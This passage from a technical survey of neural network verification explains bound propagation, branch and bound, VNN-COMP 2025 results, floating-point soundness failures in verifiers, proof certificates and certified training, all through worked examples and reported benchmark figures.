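Both slopes start at 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.4, too small for a proof. Gradient ascent raises both slopes to 1, where the bound is 0.8. Every bound along the way is valid, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is large enough. But a bad choice of slopes can give a worse bound than plain intervals, as slopes of 1 and 0 do with a bound of −0.2.

The second claim needs an upper bound. The upper line is (11/12)(z + 0.2), and adding the two lines gives f ≤ (11/12)(2·x1 + 0.4), which is at most 3.3. This is 0.05 above the claimed 3.25, so the proof fails. Adjusting α doesn't help, because the upper line has no free slope. The true maximum is 3.2, at x1 = 1.6 and x2 = 0, but the upper line allows a ReLU that receives 1.6 to output 1.65.

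One remedy is a tighter relaxation. Semidefinite programs, for example, also constrain the products of values in the network, which captures relations between neurons that separate linear bounds miss. *$(\text{DNN})^2$* (Rosen, 2026) further requires these products to be non-negative, and gets bounds that are consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite ones and often match the exact answer. Rosen solves the problem in a factorised form to keep it manageable. This search can stop at a suboptimal point, which would make the bound invalid, so he also gives a procedure that looks for a certificate of optimality. The leading competition tools mostly keep the linear bounds, which are faster to compute, and split the problem into subproblems instead.

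### Branch and bound

To prove the second claim, the verifier splits on the sign of z1. If z1 is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, and f is at most 2.2. If z1 is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs z1 exactly, but the line for the second ReLU still allows f to reach 3.3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of z2. If z2 is also zero or more, f equals 2·x1, which is at most 3.2. If z2 is negative, f equals x1 + x2, which is at most 2.2. The two sums cannot both be negative, because x1 would then be negative, and the square contains no such point. All three bounds are below 3.25, so the claim holds.

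*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier keeps a queue of cases that starts with only the original problem. It takes a case and computes a lower bound p on the margin by which the network meets the specification. If p is positive, the case is proved. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and adds two cases to the queue, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. The property is proved once the queue is empty. If every ReLU in a case has a fixed sign, no relaxation remains, and a linear program can settle the case exactly. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2^n cases. Rudy Bunel, Kohli and others showed in 2018 that several earlier verifiers were versions of this scheme.

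Each split also gives the verifier a new fact, which simple bound propagation wastes. In the case where z2 is negative, the limit of 2.2 comes from the corner x1 = 1.6, x2 = 0.6. At that corner z2 equals 1, so the corner doesn't belong to the case at all. β-CROWN uses the missing fact by adding a multiple of it to the bound. Since x1 − x2 is negative throughout the case, any β of zero or more gives

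f ≤ x1 + x2 − β(x1 − x2)

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2·x2, which is at most 1.2. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps, as it does α, instead of solving a separate linear program for every case. A graphics processor can then compute bounds for many cases at once.

Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses the same fact to shrink the box. If z2 is negative, then x1 is smaller than x2, and both must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Every later bound in that case can start from this much smaller square. If the box becomes empty, the verifier can discard the case. The team told Kaulen and colleagues that in one application, the verification of neural Lyapunov functions, clipping cuts the problem size and total running time by over 50%. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, similar to energy, whose steady decrease proves that a controlled machine settles down.

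A verifier can also split the input set. Cutting the example's square at x1 = 1 proves the second claim in one step. In the right half, both ReLUs are stable and f is at most 3.2. In the left half, linear bounds show that f is at most about 2.13. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, but it is impractical as a general method for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once creates 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

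### Clause learning and cutting planes

Solvers for logic puzzles have faced the same explosion of cases for decades. Their most important remedy is clause learning. When a solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which earlier choices caused the failure and records a clause, a rule that forbids that combination.

NeuralSAT applies clause learning to neural networks. One part chooses which ReLUs are on or off, and another computes bounds to check whether a violation is still possible under those choices. Suppose the search has fixed neurons 3, 8, 11 and 17, no violation remains possible, and the choices "3 on" and "17 off" are enough to rule one out. NeuralSAT can record the clause "3 off or 17 on". In every later branch where neuron 3 is on, neuron 17 must be on too, so the tool doesn't have to search the case where it is off. Plain branch and bound might rule out the same combination thousands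 of times, under different settings of other neurons, such as 8 and 11.

α,β-CROWN uses a similar device that comes from optimisation, the cutting plane. This is an inequality that all real solutions satisfy but that removes some of the false ones a relaxation allows. Let a and b be 1 when the two ReLUs of the example are on and 0 when they are off. The clause "a or b" is then the inequality a + b ≥ 1, which a bound computation can use directly. One component of α,β-CROWN, called BICCOS, infers cutting planes from the branches it has already searched.

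### Zonotopes and star sets

Several tools work forwards and carry a description of the whole set of possible values from layer to layer. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which describe a set by a centre and a list of independent variations. In the example, x1 = 1 + 0.6·e1 and x2 = 0.6·e2, where e1 and e2 can be anything between −1 and 1. The sums become

z1 = 1 + 0.6·e1 + 0.6·e2
z2 = 1 + 0.6·e1 − 0.6·e2

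Unlike intervals, these formulas keep the shared dependence on x2. At an unstable ReLU, the usual zonotope method encloses the graph between two parallel lines and adds one new variation for the distance between them. When the network adds the two outputs, e2 cancels, and f lies between about 0.73 and 3.3. The lower bound is enough to prove the first claim, although it is slightly weaker than 0.8 because the lower line now has the same slope as the upper one. Weighted sums of zonotopes are exact and quick to compute, and CORA processes them in large batches on a graphics processor.

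NNV and nnenum use star sets. A star set also consists of a centre and variations, but the variations must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. These inequalities let the tools handle ReLU exactly by cutting the star in two and adding z ≥ 0 to one part and z < 0 to the other. The example ends with three non-empty stars, which give the exact range of f, from 0.8 to 3.2. However, each unstable ReLU can double the number of stars, and finding a limit from a star requires solving a linear program. NNV therefore tries simulated inputs first, then looser approximations of the stars, and finally the exact method. If a property fails, the exact method can return every input that violates it, whereas most tools return only one.

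### Choosing the next split

Early splits matter most, because after a bad split the verifier repeats the same work in both branches. Most rules score each unstable ReLU with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would help, though researchers have also trained networks to choose. α,β-CROWN's usual rule, called FSB, uses such an estimate to shortlist candidates, then tries splitting each one and picks the best.

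In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the trial to two splits in a row and used it only near the top of the search. For the verifier Marabou, they scored a split by how many other ReLUs it makes stable. A split that makes *a* ReLUs stable in one branch and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). This favours balance, so 5 and 5 score about 2.3, while 9 and 1 score about 0.8.

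Lookahead's largest gain came on NAP, a set of 235 problems about patterns of neuron activity, where it raised the number that Marabou solved with one standard rule from 30 to 47, or by 57%. With the depth setting at 4 or 6 instead of 5, the number fell to 36. On two sets of handwritten-digit problems, lookahead solved slightly fewer than one of the standard rules. With α,β-CROWN, already a stronger tool, it added two solved problems across six networks and made proofs that needed branch and bound 15% to 24% faster on average. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. One took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, while a hard one dropped from 538 seconds to 66.

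Ren and colleagues' tool, BMiner, instead saves time by skipping some of the cases in the search. Along a path of the search, the margin p usually rises with each split, so BMiner estimates where p will become positive and skips the cases in between. If p is −3 at the start and −2 after two splits, a straight line reaches zero after six, so BMiner tries six splits at once and then corrects the estimate. On 500 image problems with five networks, this cut average verification time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. On individual problems, BMiner ranged from 45% faster to 17% slower, and it proved up to five more properties per network. However, both tools ran on a machine with eight processor cores, and α,β-CROWN usually gets much of its speed from graphics processors.

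These improvements are useful but modest for an exponential problem. If each additional unstable ReLU doubled the work, a 29% saving would offset about half of one.

### What the 2025 competition measured

In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues let each team choose one of three Amazon servers of equal cost, with different balances of ordinary and graphics processors. Teams had to finalize their tools' settings before the final test problems became public. Each problem had a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, with no bonus for speed. The 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track.

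| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Score with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 740.8 |
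| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling, without proof | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The last column also counts counterexamples that fall short of a violation by up to a millionth. By that measure, α,β-CROWN had the best score on all 16 regular benchmarks. It settled 2,575 of roughly 2,700 problems in the regular track (about 95%), although 1,080 of those involved small sentence classifiers from safeNLP.

The difference between the columns matters most for NNV. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 small colour photographs, it reported 190 proofs, far more than any other tool. But α,β-CROWN reported violations for 29 of the same 200 problems, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19. The main scoring gave NNV full marks, while the tolerant scoring counted 19 of its proofs as wrong and reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Rounding errors decide some of these borderline cases, and a counterexample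 that works on one machine can fail on another.

The next table gives the share of problems that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, the two tools entered in nearly every benchmark, solved under the main scoring.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 99.5% |
| safeNLP | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 90.6% |
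| CORA | Fully connected | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| cGAN | Convolutional and transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| ml4acopf | Mixed, with sines and cosines | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 91.3% | 56.5% |
| TinyImageNet | Residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 43.0% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% | 77.8% |
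| ViT | Small vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 41.5% |

(A convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image, a residual network adds shortcuts between layers, and a transformer lets each part of its input weigh every other part.)

These shares don't estimate how many ordinary networks a tool could verify. The α,β-CROWN team proposed at least seven of the 25 benchmarks. In three of them, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, it removed the images on which basic CROWN could already prove the network robust, so the remaining problems are harder than average. But the team also made the two ViT networks shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their perturbation limit is 1/255, a single brightness step, and a tool has 100 seconds per image.

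Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, computed on graphics processors. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, an advantage the scores don't measure. For future rounds, the organisers suggest less tuning, stricter tests of soundness, and fixed benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year. In the longer term, they want tools to back any claim that no violation exists with a checkable proof.

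The 2025 figures predate the 2026 competition. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that organisers would begin running the tools on 30 June and present the results in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers again ran all tools on Amazon's servers with settings supplied by the developers. The newest versions of the tools may well perform better than the tables above show.

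### ACAS Xu since 2017

ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark in common use, and it shows progress most clearly. This aircraft collision-avoidance system consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers, so a single network has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for it. Tools check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

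In the original work, a problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 the time limit was 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 problems, and PyRAT solved all but one. nnenum took less than two seconds on each of the first dozen problems, including almost a second of start-up time.

Better algorithms account for only part of this speed-up. nnenum ran on a server with 64 virtual processors, and developers have had eight years to improve their tools on the same 186 problems. Still, hardware alone is unlikely to have cut runs of several days to less than two minutes. ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes the best tools from one another, but networks of this size could be used in a real controller, and proving properties of them is now routine.

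### Size and difficulty

Difficulty does not depend only on the number of parameters. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem but only 62.5% of those for vision transformers some 2,000 times smaller. The filtering of the ViT images explains part of this difference, and most of the rest comes from what the specifications allow to change. Some VGG16 specifications let only a single, specified pixel vary. The network's first layer produces about 3.2 million numbers, but its filters are only three pixels wide, so one pixel affects at most 576 of them, and the verifier can treat the others as constants. A ViT specification lets all 3,072 input numbers vary at once. Transformers also multiply varying quantities together, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

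A network's depth also affects how hard it is to verify. In the tests by Davis and colleagues, Marabou with a standard rule solved 370 of 500 digit problems for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, and 248 for one with six layers of 256. It solved only 183 for a network with 20 layers of 20 neurons, though that network has the fewest neurons of the three. These results fit the way errors build up in bound propagation, although the researchers didn't design the tests as a controlled comparison.

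The benchmark ReluSplitter shows that the difficulty of verification depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. It rewrites a network so that the outputs stay the same but stable ReLUs become unstable. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) equals z and needs no case split. Replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same value but introduces two unstable ReLUs. Kaulen and colleagues report that, on a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the problems, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. The original networks came from earlier competitions, and the largest had 625,000 parameters.

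Limiting an attacker to a few pixels makes verification easy only if the specification names those pixels. If an attacker may choose any five pixels of a 28 by 28 image, there are about 2.4 × 10^12 possible sets. Linear bounds can cover all of them at once by assuming that the five most harmful pixels change, but each neuron's bound may assume a different five, which makes the result too loose. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the problem by the location of the changes, for instance by supposing that one particular pixel is among the five. With five changed pixels, the tool proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on small fully connected classifiers and 85.9% on small convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier method. The proofs took an average of 75 and 151 seconds, respectively.

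## Whether the verifier itself can be trusted

A proof from any of these tools can be trusted only if the deployed network computes the same function as the network in the proof. The verifier, a large program that its developers change often, must also have no bug that makes it report a false property as proved. Both assumptions have failed in tests.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16, too few to store 10^16 + 1, so the computer rounds that number to 10^16. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the steps:

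(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0
1 + (10^16 − 10^16) = 1

The second answer is the exact one. In single precision, which many networks use, the same thing happens from 2^24 (about 17 million) upwards.

Every unit in a network adds up a long list of products. An ordinary processor may add them from left to right, while a graphics processor computes many partial sums at once and then combines them. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and on some systems it changes from run to run. Changing the order usually affects only the last few digits of a score.

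*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the idealised network, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. The three numbers above show how a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Careful verifiers use outward rounding, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Even with outward rounding, a verifier that adds in the second order never has to round, so both of its bounds on the sum are 1. That is correct for the idealised network, but a deployed network that adds in the first order outputs 0. If the verifier had also used the first order, it would have enclosed 10^16 + 1 between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2, and its final range of 0 to 2 would have covered both answers.

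Outward rounding is safe if the verifier and the deployed program add in the same order with the same precision. If the order is unknown, the verifier must find the lowest and highest results over all orders to get tight limits, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the lowest result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is known to be. They therefore expect practical soundness to require an impractical amount of computation unless verifiers can make strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed and known order.

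To test existing tools, researchers added small components to a handwritten-digit classifier that respond to the machine's arithmetic instead of the picture. The altered networks were 98.11% accurate under normal conditions, but accuracy fell to 0.11% when the numerical precision or the order of addition matched the trigger. One network scored 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it handled one.

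A practically sound verifier would have proved none of the 100 test digits robust on these networks. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including DeepPoly, DeepZ, MIPVerify and two from the CROWN family. All ten configurations missed the behaviour triggered by precision. Of the three networks with behaviour triggered by order, all ten handled the easiest, six failed on the middle one, and all ten failed on the hardest. The researchers attribute the four successes on the middle network to luck.

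Szász and colleagues tried the hardest network in eight software and hardware environments and it never malfunctioned, so the order of addition that the verifiers missed was possible but had not been observed. They argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because it is very hard to list the orders that a complex system might use. The failures on precision seem easier to fix, since a user normally knows the precision of the deployed network and could specify it to the verifier.

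Numerical errors had already produced false proofs in 2021. Zombori and co-authors built a network that caused errors in the optimisation solver inside some verifiers. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it succeeded against three of the eight configurations that could be tested, all of which use optimisation in some form. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

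Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, whose developers claim it is sound under floating-point arithmetic. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the claim was unrestricted. A year later, after PyRAT had moved to a server with a graphics processor, its developers limited the claim to ordinary processors.

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which of two competition tools is right when they disagree. If the organisers accept counterexamples that narrowly miss a violation, they are in effect checking a looser specification, so a proof of the original one can still be correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If that output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result no longer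 counts against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit this is a compromise, because their reference software rounds too.

### Bugs in the program

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so the scoring could not reveal an error. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

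Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, set out to catch such mistakes by planting counterexamples that only they knew about. They trained small networks on random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. Each network had to misclassify the planted input, but training stopped increasing the wrong class's lead once it reached 0.01, since a larger lead would make the input easier to find. The network also had to resist attack everywhere else in the perturbation set. Training against new attacks kept making it vulnerable to earlier ones, so they trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together.

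They then attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps, and discarded any instance on which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks they examined closely, a planted input was on average less than 0.001 away from one that the network classified correctly. The benchmark also contains 260 instances with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every proof is false.

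Three of the four verifiers tested reported at least one false proof. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both use the library auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's 2023 version reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples in one network with a smooth activation function and two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but nobody has established the cause.

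The pooling bug makes agreement between two tools a weaker reason to trust a result. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two leading tools of the 2025 competition, both had the bug because they shared the code that contained it. The benchmark found no false proofs by PyRAT or the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither could process the transformers.

Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU, the set of logic puzzles from the previous section, for the same purpose. He generated the puzzles so that he knew each answer in advance. Only the solvable half can expose a false proof, because a proof is the right answer for the rest. The networks contain only fully connected layers and ReLUs, so they could not have exposed the pooling bug.

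The competition has yet to make full use of such benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues say only that they will explore treating known answers as the ground truth. Under the 2026 rules, a tool loses points for a false proof when some tool finds a counterexample, and the best-hidden counterexamples are the least likely to be found. Their 2026 count of incorrect results includes 955 for Agate, an early version of a new tool, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples.

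Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language models. It came second and had no incorrect results, which means that no competitor refuted any of its answers, but its code could still contain errors.

Any developer can add a partial check. The tool ACT, a 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values at each layer fall within the computed bounds. A value outside them proves that there is a bug or a rounding problem, but a clean run doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

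### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier doesn't need the exact worst order of addition to be practically sound. An overestimate is enough, and numerical analysts have long had one. If a program adds n numbers in any order, its rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (|x1| + … + |xn|)

where u is the largest relative error in a single rounding, about 1.1 × 10^−16 in double precision. For the three numbers above, this gives about 4.4, so the sum lies between −3.4 and 5.4. The range includes both 0 and 1, but it is much wider than it needs to be. The suspected NP-hardness is thus an obstacle to tight bounds more than to sound ones. Over several layers, though, loose bounds can grow until they prove nothing.

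Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, avoids much of this growth by starting from a simpler kind of proof. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast an output can change. If the input moves by a straight-line distance ε, the margin between two classes changes by at most Lε. When the margin at x is larger than Lε for every competing class, every input within ε of x gets the same answer as x.

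For the two-ReLU network of the previous section, L is 2. Its output at (1, 0) exceeds the threshold by 1.5, so the check certifies every ε below 0.75. In larger networks, L is calculated from each layer's weights and is usually an overestimate. The check is very fast, and researchers have applied real-number versions of it to networks with billions of parameters.

Rounding breaks this argument because it can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. No value of L can account for that. Murray therefore keeps the L of the idealised network and separately bounds how far rounding can shift the margin anywhere within ε of x. Call this limit d. In simplified form, the computed margin at x may be too high by d, and the one at the altered input too low by d, so the check becomes

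margin > Lε + 2d

The theory covers fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding of their own, such as ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh. It also assumes that the machine rounds the result of every operation to the nearest number it can represent, as the usual standard prescribes.

Murray tested the method on five image classifiers, trained on data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on HIGGS, a set of physics measurements. The method took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and processed all 500,000 HIGGS test cases. Allowing for rounding only slightly reduced the share of inputs that were both correctly classified and certified, except on CIFAR-10. There, Murray recovered most of the loss by running the network in higher precision before deployment to measure its actual rounding errors.

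In single precision, the graphics-processor verifier of the rival tool ERAN certified almost no inputs on four of the five image classifiers, mainly because it uses looser margins for its own rounding errors. Murray's method certified more inputs than ERAN on four of the five and was over ten times faster. The method's own developers ran this comparison, and the models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from earlier work on Lipschitz-based checks.

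Another remedy is to change the deployed network to use fixed-point arithmetic, which represents every number as a whole multiple of one small unit. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding errors have a known limit, which makes practically sound verification possible. The network then has to work at that lower precision.

### Checking the proof instead of the program

A verifier can also produce a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that another program can check. For the claim that the two-ReLU network never exceeds 3.25, the certificate would list the three cases from branch and bound, with the numbers behind each bound, such as β = 1 for the case where only the first ReLU is on. The verifier may have needed many gradient steps to find that β, but the checker can confirm the resulting bound of 1.2 with one line of arithmetic, using exact fractions if necessary. A bug in the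 search can't produce a false proof, because any β of zero or more gives a valid bound. The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility. The checker can be far smaller than the verifier, so proving it correct is much more realistic.

The drawback is that the certificate must account for every case in the search, and a hard problem may need millions of cases. The checker also needs its own definition of each layer. An independent definition of average pooling would have exposed the auto_LiRPA bug, but ONNX has no formal semantics for determining which definition is right. Each existing proof-producing tool is tied to a particular verifier, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so it can't check other verifiers' results. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on generating and checking proofs, but the 2026 competition still did not require them, according to Ladner and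 colleagues.

When the method is simple enough, researchers can verify the whole certifier. Tobler and co-authors did this for a Lipschitz-based certifier that calculates with exact fractions. Its code provably meets its specification, but that specification describes a network over the real numbers. Murray found false certificates for networks that run in floating point. Exact fractions also made calculating L impractically slow for larger networks. Murray replaced them with double-precision arithmetic that tracks its own rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster and still never underestimates L.

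Murray's certifier has the opposite gap. The theory accounts for floating point, and the proof checker Rocq has confirmed it, apart from some standard facts about matrices that the theory takes as axioms. But a separate, unverified Python program produced the results. Murray used generative AI to develop both the theory and the program. Rocq checks every step of the theory whoever wrote it, so a reader mainly has to examine the definitions, axioms and final theorems, but the Python code has had no comparable check.

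### Malicious and ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues and Zombori and co-authors both designed their networks to make verifiers give wrong results. Rounding might therefore pose little risk to a developer who trains a network honestly. Murray tested this on three ordinary networks that the certifier by Tobler and co-authors was built to handle.

He first searched very close to the boundaries between classes for any false certificates. He found 30 for each network, but only for ε between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 normally used. He then started from certified test images and searched within the normal ε for another valid image that the network classified differently, but found none.

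Murray then changed some constants in the networks so that their rounding errors grew about a millionfold while their exact outputs stayed almost the same. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search now refuted 24 of those certificates. For similarly altered networks, it refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The number of invalid certificates may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

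For rounding errors, the objection largely holds for naturally trained networks in single precision, provided the certificate leaves some slack. It is weaker for verifiers that compute exact limits, which leave no slack to absorb an error. The disputed CIFAR-100 results in the 2025 competition involved no malicious supplier. Lower precision also narrows the safety margin. When Murray ran the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at ε values of up to 0.009, about a sixteenth of the smallest value in normal use.

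The objection does not hold for software bugs, because an honest developer whose network has an unusual pooling layer could have received a false proof from either of the two leading tools.

It also fails when the person who checks a network didn't train it. A supplier who wants the network to pass has a motive to exploit rounding and may know which hardware the buyer will use. An accuracy test on that hardware would expose the networks that Szász and colleagues built, because their accuracy collapses when the trigger is active. But it would not expose Murray's altered MNIST network, which loses only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy in the arithmetic that makes some of its certificates false.

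## Training networks so that robustness can be proved

A reliable verifier can't prove a network robust if it isn't, and it often runs out of time on a network that is. Developers can reduce both problems by training the network to be robust and easy to verify. This usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### The worst loss in the perturbation set

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an example. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If the right class leads its rivals by margins m1, m2 and so on, the cross-entropy is

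log(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …)

which is close to zero when every lead is large. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed minimising the worst loss in the perturbation set instead of the loss at the original input. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the goal as a minimum over a maximum. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over examples x with label y, of

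max over all x′ within ε of x of loss(f(x′; θ), y)

Finding this maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, and training would have to do it for every example on every pass through the data. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an altered input found by an attack such as PGD, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound, computed by bound propagation.

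De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two seven-layer networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation limit was 2/255. The network trained on attacks classified 88.23% of unaltered images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack. Yet a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved it robust on only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network trained partly on bounds classified 81.55% of unaltered images correctly and 70.71% under attack, and the verifier proved it robust on 64.4% of the same 500 images.

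AutoAttack found no adversarial examples for most of the images where the proof failed, so the attack-trained network may well be robust on them, but its user has no proof of this.

### Interval training step by step

In 2019, Kohli and colleagues used the interval bound for training. For each layer, the program keeps a centre c and a radius r for every value. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into a new centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. ReLU then acts on the two ends, c − r and c + r. Each layer needs two matrix products instead of one, which is fast enough to repeat millions of times.

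At the last layer, the program computes a lower limit on the right class's lead over each rival and puts these limits into the cross-entropy formula. Suppose "sloth" leads "race car" by 4 and "ostrich" by 3 on the unaltered photograph. The ordinary loss is then about 0.07. If the intervals give lower limits of only 1.2 and −0.3, the worst-case loss is about 0.97. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the worst-case loss, just as it would for the ordinary loss.

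The two-ReLU network from the section on verifiers shows what happens to the weights. Let w be the weight on x2:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2)

With w = 1 and a perturbation limit of 0.6 around the point (1, 0), intervals prove only that f is at least 0, which is below the threshold of 0.5, although the true minimum is 0.8. With w = 0.2, each sum is at least 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28, so f is at least 0.56 and intervals alone prove the claim. However, f now equals 2·x1 throughout the square, so it no longer depends on x2 there. If x2 carried useful information, the network would be easier to verify but less accurate.

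Training can't start at the full radius in this example. When w = 1, the lower limit of both sums is −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. A small change in w makes no difference to that zero, so the gradient is zero too and gives no direction. At a radius of 0.3, the lower limit of each sum is 0.7 − 0.3w, and the gradient correctly favours a smaller w. Developers therefore start with a tiny ε and increase it gradually, a phase they call ramp-up. Many also begin with the ordinary loss and shift to the worst-case loss by minimising

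κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

while κ falls from 1 towards 0. Later researchers dropped this shift as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it crucial for the best results with older methods.

Early interval training needed hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data) for ramp-up alone. Better starting weights and a penalty on wide intervals, introduced in 2021, shortened the ramp-up. De Palma's schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 160 epochs, of which one uses the ordinary loss and 80 are ramp-up. A training run took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor. Verifying the resulting network on the whole test set would take an estimated 30 hours.

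### Why looser bounds can train better

In practice, the loosest bounds, intervals, have produced the best networks, even though linear bounds such as CROWN's are usually tighter. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds.

CROWN's rule for choosing slopes shows the difficulty. Suppose the sum z entering a ReLU lies between −1 and 0.99. Because the upper limit is smaller in size than the lower one, the rule uses a flat line at zero as the lower bound on the ReLU's output. If a training step raises the upper limit to 1.01, the rule switches to the line z, and the bound's lowest value jumps from 0 to −1 although the network has hardly changed. The interval bound is 0 in both cases. Such jumps disrupt gradient descent, which relies on small steps having small effects. They don't matter after training, when the weights are fixed, so the tighter bounds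 are preferable for verification.

Some methods combine interval bounds with tighter ones. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN bounds only for the final output, then moves towards pure interval bounds during ramp-up. Researchers are also trying to smooth the loss so that tight bounds can be used in training, because networks trained with them can represent a richer set of functions.

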